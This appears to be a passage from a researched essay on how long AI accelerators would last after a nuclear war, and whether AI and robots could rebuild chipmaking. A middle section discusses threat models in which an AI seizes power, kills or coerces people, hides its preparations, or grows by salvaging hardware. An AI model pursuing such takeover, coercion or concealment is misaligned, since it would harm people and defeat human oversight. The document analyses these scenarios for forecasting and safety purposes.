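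The parts around the accelerator are simpler. The bearings in fans and pumps wear out, and many power supplies contain capacitors filled with a liquid that dries out over the years. Solid-state drives (SSDs) wear out with repeated writing. They also store data as electric charge, which leaks away when the drive has no power, so a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) could become unreadable after a few years on an unpowered SSD. Survivors would want several copies of the weights, some on hard disks or magnetic tape, and would have to recopy them regularly.

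Meta, the American company behind Facebook, has published some of the most detailed fault counts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 from a newer job on about 32,000 GPUs. It gives a rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, which implies that the job ran for about 74 days if each server held eight GPUs.

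| Part | Common causes of failure | Interruptions, 2024 job | Interruptions, 2026 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU processor | Worn wiring, ageing transistors, cracked solder | 148 | 50 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Heat, weak cells, faulty connections between dies | 72 | 155 |
| PCIe devices (GPUs and drives, as the server's internal data links see them) | Uncorrectable errors, bad connections | Not listed | 122 |
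| Network switches and cables | Failing optical parts, loose plugs | 35 | 36 |
| SSDs | Worn cells, faulty built-in software | 3 | 30 |
| Power supplies | Dried-out capacitors | 3 | Not listed |
| Cooling | Worn bearings, leaks | Not listed | 2 |

Failed power supplies and fans rarely stopped these jobs, probably in part because servers have spares of both and can keep running when one fails. SSD failures rose because a bug in the drives' built-in software stopped them from accepting new data. The manufacturer can send a fix for such a bug in peacetime, but survivors of a war might have to keep using drives with the bug.

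Some faulty chips keep running but give wrong answers, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two during Gemini training, and warns that heavy use can expose defects that factory tests missed. In Meta's newer job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 of a model's 2 trillion weights suddenly jumped to enormous values. Meta now runs the same short training job several times on its servers and compares the results. Survivors could do this without outside help, and would need to do it more often as their chips aged.

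### How fast the stock would shrink

In the Llama 3 job, the processor and HBM faults add up to 220 in 54 days. That is 1.3% of the 16,384 GPUs, or about 9% a year. If every fault killed an accelerator and nobody repaired any, half would be gone after a little over seven years. (Meta's printed percentages fit 126 faulty GPUs rather than 148, which would lower the rate to 8%. But the counts in the list add up to 419 only with 148.)

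The 2026 job had 205 such faults among roughly twice as many GPUs, or about 3% a year. At that rate, half the stock would still work after 23 years. Some of the 122 PCIe faults also involved GPUs, and if all of them had been dead GPUs, the rate would be 5%.

Both figures could be too high or too low. Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop in processor faults partly to removing faulty GPUs quickly. That prevents interruptions but doesn't make any chip last longer, so 3% may be too low. But a restart clears many faults, so counting faults can also overstate how many chips die. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's monitoring system detected about 44,000 failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. Few of those can have been dead chips, since that is more than four failures per GPU and training still ran 97% of the time.

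Claims about how long AI chips last often confuse how quickly they wear out with when it makes economic sense to replace them. Experts in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) estimated that AI chips last 18 months to three years in training work, then several more years in lighter work. They gave the familiar figure of five to seven years for how often companies replace ordinary processors. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders that the chips and servers in its cloud business have a useful life of five to six years, according to Fortune (2026).

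Owners expect to want a newer chip after these times because it would do more work for the same electricity. After a war nobody could buy a newer chip, so only physical failure would limit how long the existing ones stayed in use.

There is less evidence on physical failure. Shilov reports that an unnamed Google architect expects data-centre GPUs to last only one to three years under heavy use. The software engineer Sean Goedecke collects evidence that they last longer. Google has said it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full use, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, a GPU from 2020. An anonymous commenter described a university cluster that lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, which is under 4% a year. Goedecke's evidence is anecdotal, but it fits Meta's counts much better than the architect's claim does.

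The last two columns of the table use the low and high estimates for volume production in the plant-loss case.

| Yearly loss | Basis | Half gone after | Left after 10 years | Left after 15.5 years | Left after 42 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Meta's 2026 job | 23 years | 74% | 62% | 28% |
| 5% | The same, with every PCIe fault | 13.5 years | 60% | 45% | 12% |
| 9% | Llama 3 job | 7 years | 39% | 23% | 2% |
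| 29% | Half dead in two years, as the architect's claim suggests | 2 years | 3% | 0.5% | Almost none |

The table uses a constant failure rate, which is roughly accurate only in the middle of a machine's life. Machines fail more often when they are new, because some have hidden defects, and when they are old, because they wear out. No one has run a large fleet of modern accelerators for even ten years, so the last column is little more than a guess.

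### Making the chips last

Companies already keep spare machines, but they also rely on suppliers for repairs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model on 60 servers, with four more in reserve and hardware trouble almost every week. In *SIGMA* (2025), a report on a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators, the main delay in repairing servers was waiting for the outside firm that serviced the accelerators. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many repairs needing the manufacturer. If IBM was counting servers, as it probably was, between a fifth and almost half would fail within a year.

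Survivors could get around much of this by taking parts from broken servers. Suppose a server has eight accelerators and each has a 9% chance of failing in a year. After a year, 91% of the accelerators would still work, but only 47% of the servers would have all eight working (0.91 to the power of 8). By moving accelerators between servers, technicians could fill almost twice as many. As with EUV scanners, a stock of one model would last longer than a mixed one. In some newer systems, several accelerators share a board with other processors, so technicians would have to swap the whole board.

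Cooler running would slow some kinds of wear a great deal. The engineer James Black worked out in the 1960s how long a metal wire lasts before the current wears it through:

typical lifetime = A × J⁻ⁿ × e^(E/kT)

Here A depends on the wire, J is the current per unit of cross-section, and n is usually between 1 and 2. E is the energy an atom needs to move, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and T is the temperature in kelvin. If the current stays the same, A and J cancel out when we compare two temperatures. For a chip that runs at 55°C (328 K) instead of 85°C (358 K), with E at 0.7 electronvolts:

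lifetime ratio = e^[(0.7 / 8.617 × 10⁻⁵) × (1/328 − 1/358)] ≈ 8

The answer depends heavily on E, which varies with the metal and the layers around it. The wire would last about four times as long if E were 0.5 electronvolts, and about 14 times as long if it were 0.9.

An accelerator would not last eight times as long, though, because other parts fail too. If worn wiring caused a third of the 9% yearly loss, cooling would cut that third from 3% to about 0.4%. The total yearly loss would fall to 6.4%, and half the stock would still work after about ten and a half years instead of seven. Heat also speeds up transistor ageing and dries out capacitors, so the real benefit might be larger.

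Cooling does not prevent failures from manufacturing defects, power surges, software bugs or clumsy repairs, and it barely affects bit flips from cosmic rays. Fans that run faster to cool the chips wear out sooner. Changes in temperature do the most damage to solder, so daily power cuts could crack solder joints however cool the chips ran. The colder climate after a nuclear war would make cooling easier, but operators would have to keep soot and damp out of the air they drew in.

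Running chips more slowly would help too. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. If operators cut the speed by 30% and the voltage by 15%, power would fall by about half (0.7 × 0.85² = 0.51). Two chips on those settings would use about as much electricity as one at full speed and do 1.4 times the work. Each chip would also carry less current, so its wiring would last longer, though lower voltage makes soft errors more likely.

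Survivors might well have more chips than they could power. To see what that would mean, suppose that:

- A region has 59,000 working accelerators of one model, equal to 1% of NVIDIA's estimated sales in 2026.
- Each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling.
- The region can spare 20 megawatts for them. That is 1% of the supply in the earlier example of a region of 20 million people.

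Twenty megawatts would run about 13,300 accelerators and leave 45,700 in storage. If 9% of the running accelerators failed each year, technicians would replace about 1,200 a year from storage, and the stored ones would last 38 years. If another 2% of the stored ones failed each year, they would last about 28 years. The number running would start to fall only after the stored ones ran out. A region that ran all 59,000 from the start would need almost 90 megawatts and would have about 4,200 left after 28 years.

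So a shortage of electricity could keep an AI running for longer, at a lower level. In this example, the AI would run for over a decade longer than the low estimate for the plant-loss case, but not as long as the high estimate. Stored chips would need a dry building and someone to guard them, and the region would need enough working power supplies, drives and network parts to run them.

An AI on a small grid would also have to avoid sudden changes in load. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that power use can swing by tens of megawatts at once when thousands of GPUs pause together during training. A swing of even 10 megawatts could trip a small isolated grid. Answering questions strains the grid less than training does, since servers can work independently. This also makes it easier to keep running when parts fail. At Meta's 2026 rate, a single server has an interruption about once every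 14 months, while Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training job on 100,000 GPUs has one every 18 minutes.

Keeping an AI running takes few chips. A model with 2 trillion weights, at one byte each, fills 2,000 gigabytes. The memory of 25 H100s would hold it, and a few more would provide working memory. Smaller models need far less. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the leading models. An AI could therefore move to gaming computers with some loss of ability. These are far more numerous than data-centre servers and spread across many more cities.

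### More chips, more work per chip, or a more capable AI

An AI could expand by running on more chips. Within a region, the extra chips would have to come from repairs, from other data centres, or from a fab once it was making older-generation replacements.

It could also get more useful work from each chip. Engineers do this by storing a model's weights in fewer bits, reducing the time chips sit idle waiting for data, or training a small model to imitate a large one. The same chip can then produce more answers of about the same quality.

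A more capable model can solve problems that the earlier version could not solve at any speed. Producing one usually takes new training. More efficient software can free up computing time for that training, but a model that needs only a tenth of the computing to run is not automatically more capable.

Modest gains in software efficiency would offset the loss of chips. If the stock of working chips shrank by 9% a year, 39% would be left after ten years, but software that got 10% more efficient each year would fully offset that loss. The table shows useful computing after ten years as a multiple of the starting level.

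| Yearly software gain | With 3% of chips lost a year | With 9% of chips lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 43 | 22 |

At a 9% annual loss, a tenfold improvement in efficiency would offset the first 24 years of losses, even if efficiency never improved further. Offsetting 42 years of losses would take about a fiftyfold improvement.

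### What software progress is worth without new hardware

Recent progress has been much faster than 10% a year, but many measures of it include better hardware. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about thirteenfold a year. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips. If chip performance per dollar rose by 40% a year, the fall without that improvement would be about ninefold. Prices also fall when companies accept lower profits, which would not help survivors.

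Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models, which many companies can compete to host, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. They found that software efficiency improved about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for training halves every eight months, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated an improvement of about fourfold a year. The three estimates agree well, although they measure different things.

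*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a higher estimate, with the training compute needed to reach a given capability falling by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. It compares the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. This kind of catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier, since later developers can learn from the earlier model and even train on its answers. Survivors who held a leading model could do the same to make smaller copies of it, but this would not take them past it. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of this kind by almost a factor of ten.

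The experiment closest to survivors' situation held the amount of computing fixed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. In the largest runs, which used 10¹⁹ calculations per model, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The recipes alone improved by about 24% a year, more than twice the rate needed to offset a 9% loss of chips.

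Survivors could not count on the larger part of that gain, because much of it came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better, and there would be little new web data to collect after a war. Patel and Han have the same worry about peacetime, since developers can only filter a fixed collection so much. AI-written text might fill the gap, but they did not test this. They also think filtering may matter less for large models, which can absorb poor data without much harm.

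The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a set level of performance on eight H100s in the least time, also measures progress on fixed hardware. Entrants cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 3 minutes by mid-2025, and later records have come in much smaller steps. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* sorts the improvements by type, using the logs that entrants publish. The early fifteenfold gain shows how much waste software can contain. It is weaker evidence about a leading model, because developers of such models have already removed the easiest waste and because the contest rewards reaching an old target sooner rather than reaching a new one.

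Some gains also depend on the chip. NVIDIA's newest accelerators, for example, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot do. Storing weights in 4 bits would still save memory on H100s, but it would not speed up the arithmetic.

Another recent measure, pretraining loss, shows a seemingly dramatic improvement but is less informative about fixed hardware. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI published its models' loss on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that this loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

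The newer models may have used much more computing power. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. If so, the jump was partly a one-time catch-up that survivors could not repeat. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so an AI can improve a lot without better pretraining. But companies also used more and more computing power on the later stages.

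### Would progress continue if computing power stopped growing?

All measured progress in AI software so far happened while computing power was growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Researchers disagree about how much software would improve if that growth stopped, even with AI systems doing the research.

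Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought describes a possible feedback loop in which a more efficient AI runs more copies of itself on the same chips, the copies do more research, and the research makes the AI more efficient. Whether progress speeds up depends on what he calls *r*, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1 and more time if *r* is below 1, though progress doesn't stop in that case.

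METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, while growth in the company's training compute had not accelerated. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra research labour hardly helps unless computing grows faster too. He still thinks a shortage of computing could plausibly cap progress at several times today's pace. Even that pace would be far more than survivors needed to make up for failing chips. However, Anthropic's stock of chips was growing throughout, so its experience doesn't show what would happen with a shrinking stock.

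The main technical objection is that some methods work well only at large scale. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A company trains a model with 10²⁵ calculations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so the new methods look about three times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, the old methods might have needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the new ones, which would make the new methods 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson concludes that the effect is probably small, because companies measure progress every few months and scale changes little in that time.

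This effect could grow over time for survivors. A company that increases the size of its training runs each year finds methods that were useless at the old scale. A region whose runs stayed the same size for 20 years would find fewer and fewer such methods, and one whose runs shrank would find that some existing methods no longer helped. Patel and Han argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made it possible to use larger amounts of computing, which survivors would not have.

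How much computing the research needs depends on the size of the experiments. One of Patel and Han's largest runs would take a single H100 about seven hours, so the region with 13,300 accelerators could do more than 40,000 such runs a day if it used them for nothing else. Repeating Meta's Llama 3 training would occupy the same accelerators for more than a month, even if they were NVIDIA's latest. Survivors could therefore run many small experiments but very few large ones. The AI could keep improving for many years if small experiments reliably predict what works in a large model, but most of its ideas would go untested if their results are often misleading.

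Optimists can point out that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that an AI could think longer before choosing which experiments to run. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has also noted that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by simple trial and error. However, Epoch AI's *The future of AI* includes a July 2026 report arguing that the difficulty of splitting up research and combining the results could hold back even millions of AI researchers.

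A shrinking stock of chips can also do only a limited amount of computing. If all the chips ran from the start and 9% failed each year, their total output would equal about 11 years of work by the full stock. At a 3% loss, it would equal about 33 years. Research would have to share that computing with everything else people wanted from the AI, such as planning food supplies, diagnosing illness or helping engineers rebuild a scanner. Early research would be useful for longest, because every later calculation would benefit from it, but people would also have the most urgent need of the chips for other work in the first years after a war.

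## Whether AI and robots could do the rebuilding

An AI that helped engineers rebuild a scanner would still depend on those engineers. If AI and robots could do the whole job themselves, new chips might come sooner, and an AI would have less reason to want people to survive a war.

### The argument from dependence

In 2022 the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a very capable AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied that the AI would probably lose too in that case. Power stations and the industry that makes GPUs both need staff and spare parts, and much of the GPU industry's knowledge is in the heads of its engineers. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs last five to seven years. That is probably too short, but even longer-lasting GPUs would eventually need replacing.

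A capable AI might work out how to run power stations and fabs without people. AI Impacts agrees but argues that the AI could not be confident of succeeding until it had tried. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce the risk of failure but not remove it, since most people have such hands and still could not repair a lithography scanner.

The AI could practise chipmaking first, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice. Although it may be very hard to catch an AI lying about its goals, a chip factory is difficult to hide. This argument is weaker if companies automate chipmaking for profit, because an AI could then learn the work openly, on its owner's orders.

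The AI might try to keep the necessary people alive and force or persuade them to work. AI Impacts thinks this would be harder than winning over a small, chosen group, because the people with the right skills are spread around the world.

An AI might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that an AI with long-term goals would need to survive to pursue them, and that one without such goals would have less reason to seize power. It concedes that some people commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar. But an AI with a goal it could achieve within three years would have a reason to seize power and little reason to worry about its chips in year ten.

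On the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), one reader argued that an AI able to kill everyone at once would already have made itself independent of people. Another expected the easiest route to independence to involve keeping some people alive, perhaps for generations. A third imagined an AI that seized data centres and power without thinking ahead, then needed maintenance when nobody was left to do it. This third point matters most for a war, because an AI's dependence on people can deter it only if it understands that it depends on them.

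A nuclear war would probably leave many people alive, so an AI could survive one without being self-sufficient. It would need only enough people able and willing to supply power, repairs and eventually chips. But the AI could not choose which engineers and factories survived, or rehearse the recovery beforehand.

### Growing by salvage

The AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that a capable AI could keep itself running with very little hardware. In an online discussion, he asked readers to imagine that everyone has died and that one AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, is running on a single chip with its own solar panel and two robots. The robots can salvage more chips and panels, each pair running another copy of the AI, and build more robots from scrap to speed up the work. Byrnes asked what exactly would break within weeks or months.

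Byrnes's critic had said that the power generators would fail, leaving the AI without electricity even if it could make GPUs. When Byrnes pointed out that the AI in his scenario did not use the grid, the critic agreed that it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully.

The critic conceded a lot, but only about an imaginary AI. Byrnes chose the example to be simple, and it assumes several things that are in doubt:

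- One chip can run an AI as capable as a brilliant person. The largest models need many chips, though smaller ones can run on one.
- The robots can find, test and repair parts, and build more robots, without human help.
- Nobody else wants the parts. After a nuclear war, survivors would want the solar panels for water pumps and hospitals.

The supply of salvaged chips would also limit the AI's growth. Suppose a region has 59,000 accelerators, as in the earlier example, and 5% of them fail each year whether or not the AI is using them. If the number in use started at one and doubled every year, it would peak at around 28,000 after about 15 years and then decline. From then on, the AI could grow only by making its software more efficient or by making chips. In the specialist-loss case, where most of the experts are gone, the low estimate for producing new leading-edge chips in volume is 26.5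 years. Salvage could therefore give the AI more time, but the AI would still have to work out how to make mirrors, resist and masks.

### Two forecasts of self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed that AI would no longer need people if, after everyone suddenly died, AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely, starting with the chips, factories, power stations and robots they already had. At first they could make room for more copies by improving their software, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, make wafers and build new fabs.

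The test depends on both what AI can do and what people have let it do. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, gives the example of an AI that could run power stations in a world where people still run them. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build and deploy robots fast enough to save the grid. Cotra doubts that such a gap between what AI can do and what it is used for would last long. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their work within a couple of years of the technology being ready.

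In a June 2026 debate with Timothy B. Lee, Cotra put the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at above 50%. Lee put the chance within twenty years at under 10%. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world spread slowly even after they work. Six years earlier, he had written that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but he expects them to take years more to replace most taxis. Once someone has a humanoid robot that can do what a person can, he thinks it will take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million to a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

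The two disagree about why today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects the AI that controls them is more of a problem than their bodies. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it. Clara Collier, the moderator, brought up roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that see less well than human eyes.

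Lee also worries about repair. People can work for decades and heal from minor injuries like a cut finger, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not be worth buying. Cotra asked whether a steady yearly doubling in production would resolve this concern. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once production takes off, but he thinks reliability does not improve as predictably. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

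Cotra and Lee came closer to agreeing about a weaker kind of independence, in which an AI directs unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra thought the AI might need only a few thousand people if they worked alongside millions of robots. Lee's first guess was tens of millions of people, because physical jobs are scattered around the world. If the AI needed something from a mine in Chile, for example, someone would have to be at that mine.

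Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. She would like researchers to map every step of the work and track how the number falls. Our earlier estimate that a small chip industry would need a population of 20 million is in the same range, but both figures are guesses.

Lee also takes seriously a route that avoids robots, in which a superintelligent AI designs microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves. An AI that could do this might not need EUV scanners or any other part of today's chip industry. She thinks this could take decades to develop.

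In a later post, Planned Obsolescence divides automation into stages. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce anything at all without people, however badly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and may already have reached it. She expects AI production, which includes chips, fabs and power, to reach it later. A barely adequate AI could probably keep a healthy industry running poorly, but rebuilding a ruined industry would require a much more capable one.

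### Robots in late 2026

Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). Other counts for the same period range from 19,100 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026) to more than 40,000 from China alone (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Differing definitions of a humanoid may explain some of the gap, since several companies sell half-size or wheeled models.

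Few of these robots do factory work. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that over 60% went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. That puts roughly 4,000 of the approximately 22,000 robots in factories and warehouses. Gasgoo reports that robots from AgiBot, the largest maker, test tablets on a production line in Nanchang at the factory's normal pace.

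Tesla's experience with its Optimus robot supports Lee's worries about hands and repair. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports that output rose about tenfold in a few months, but that Tesla is still struggling to make the robots reliably. Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026) reports that the company was building several hundred a week by August. Tesla keeps most of them for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas.

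In October, Elon Musk postponed deliveries of Tesla's Optimus robot to other companies until around the end of 2027. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk first wants to be sure a robot will not wear out after a month of use. He called the hand the main difficulty, because the fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough for constant use. Tesla also has unsolved problems with the robot's AI, so Cotra could be right about brains as well.

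Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. IDC expects shipments to exceed 750,000 by 2030. If that is a yearly figure, shipments would roughly double each year from 2026. If they kept doubling for another six years, the total shipped would reach about 95 million by the end of 2036, close to the low end of the range Lee thinks necessary and within about a year of Cotra's ten-year mark. But if each robot lasted only a year, about half of them would already have worn out. On these numbers, Cotra's forecast depends more on how long robots last than on how fast factories can make them.

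Ordinary industrial robots, most of them arms fixed in one place, are far more common than humanoids. Factories had 5 million in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is more than double the number seven years earlier, but the growth is much slower than the yearly doubling forecast for humanoids.

### How much faster could AI make chip production grow?

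Coleman, in *John Coleman's Shortform*, considers an AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. Coleman builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States. He estimates that such an AI would speed up the growth of chip output by only 20–30% over the next two to three years. Capacity for the most advanced chips would grow by about 17–18% a year instead of 14%. He says the estimate is ultimately a guess, although he is fairly confident about what would hold production back:

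- **Scanners.** ASML's suppliers need time to grind optics and expand their factories, however good the planning is.
- **Yield.** Thousands of steps interact in ways that nobody can simulate fully, so engineers have to process real wafers and see what fails.
- **Waiting.** Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, and some equipment faults only appear after weeks of running.

Adding humanoid robots would barely change his estimate. Advanced fabs already run automatically except for maintenance and repair, where a robot that fitted the wrong seal could ruin an expensive tool. People are also fairly quick to train. Entry-level technicians can learn the basics in 8 to 10 weeks, and a full qualification takes about two years.

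Coleman's post gives ASML's output of EUV machines as both 65 a quarter and 65 a year. The yearly figure matches ASML's plan for 2026. His growth rates may be too low. If ASML makes the capacity increases it has planned for 2027 and is considering for 2028, the world's EUV fleet will grow by 22–24% a year, which is faster than Coleman expects advanced capacity to grow even with the AI he imagines. The comparison is rough, because newer chips need more EUV layers and memory makers buy some of the machines, but it suggests that strong demand alone can ease some of the limits he describes.

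The research group Forethought expects much faster growth in the long run. It argues that AI could first raise physical output about tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. Robot factories could then take over and double in number roughly once a year.

Forethought bases the yearly doubling on two calculations. In the first, American manufacturers produce about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment, so they could replace all their equipment in about two years if they made nothing else. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. In the second, a $100,000 robot working day and night does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months, or about a year after adjusting for the cost of new factories and for savings on human labour.

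Coleman's and Forethought's numbers differ partly because he looks at the next few years of chipmaking, while Forethought looks at all of industry after robots can do every physical job. Forethought's averages are a poor guide to chipmaking. A factory that makes steel frames can help to build another within months, while Zeiss needs a year to make the optics for one high-NA scanner. Forethought warns that one kind of equipment that is slow to build could hold back all the rest.

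### What a war would change

In Cotra's test, a plague kills people but leaves every machine intact. A nuclear war would, in some places, destroy machines and leave people alive. An AI industry that could pass her test before the war could fail it afterward if the war destroyed the only plant that polished EUV mirrors, because replacing people with robots would not by itself create a second supplier.

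Doubling the number of factories would also be harder. Forethought's estimate assumes that everything machines produce goes into making more machines. People today reinvest only about a fifth of output, which would stretch the doubling time from one year to five. Survivors who were short of food might reinvest less. Over 12 years, the low estimate for a new scanner in the plant-loss case, the number of factories would grow about 4,000-fold if it doubled every year, but only about fivefold if it doubled every five years.

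Replacement robots would also be scarce. IDC puts China's share of humanoid shipments at 78%, and the Chinese industry body puts it at 97%, so a war that cut off China would cut off most of the supply. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* ("Optimus enters production, but Musk cools expectations"; 易, 2026) reports that an Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that Musk expects the weakest supplier to limit output. Robots also need chips. Tesla plans to put its new AI5 processor, which is made in other companies' fabs, in Optimus in 2027.

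Survivors could strip some robots to repair others. With 1,000 humanoids, they would have 2,000 hands. If they ran 100 robots at a time, those hands would last ten months if each hand survived a month of use, or ten years if each survived a year, though the robots' other parts would also have to last that long. A mechanical gripper that could only hold a wrench might therefore be more useful than a fragile humanlike hand. Lee similarly points out that in peacetime, people could redesign machines with bigger knobs to suit clumsy robots.

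Fab automation would help less with a restart than with normal production. Machines already carry wafers from tool to tool in a working fab, but a restart consists mostly of the maintenance and repair that Coleman says people still do, such as checking pipes, replacing filters and finding unexpected damage. The 2021 repairs at Naka, for example, needed many workers from outside companies.

An AI would probably contribute more at first by directing people than by controlling robots. It could show a farmer how to replace a pump in a fab, watch through a camera and stop the farmer before something broke. This would matter most in the specialist-loss case, where survivors are available to do the work but lack experience. The AI would still need to know what technicians never wrote down, or learn it from failed wafers.

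Robots would have a clear advantage where fallout kept people away. At 0.1 grays an hour, a person would probably receive a fatal dose in about 50 hours, while ordinary electronics would last about 1,000 hours. A few robots with simple grippers could drain the pipes and dry out an abandoned fab before its first winter, perhaps years before a crew could return. Either operators in a shielded room would have to direct the robots by radio, or an AI would have to direct them.

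The table shows estimates of how much AI could shorten the work on a new scanner in the plant-loss case. The estimates assume that AI makes some of the work, such as design, calculation and diagnosis, ten times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest.

| Share of the time that AI cuts tenfold | Low estimate, 12 years without AI | High estimate, 25 years without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.3 years | 19.4 years |
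| 50% | 6.6 years | 13.8 years |
| 75% | 3.9 years | 8.1 years |

Nobody has measured the share. Polishing and wafer runs suggest it is low, although AI might also reduce the number of attempts needed. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave 3 to 6 years in the 75% row, because engineers and robots would still have to make and test the parts. The AI would also need chips and electricity, and might have to compete with hospitals and farms for both.

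An AI's ability to rebuild would depend heavily on when the war happened. In 2027, it would have perhaps tens of thousands of humanoid robots available, most of them designed to dance, greet shoppers or collect data. In the late 2030s, it might have tens of millions, with years of practice in mines, power stations and fabs. The argument from AI's dependence on people is strongest now and will weaken as companies automate those jobs, unless they leave some of the essential ones to people.
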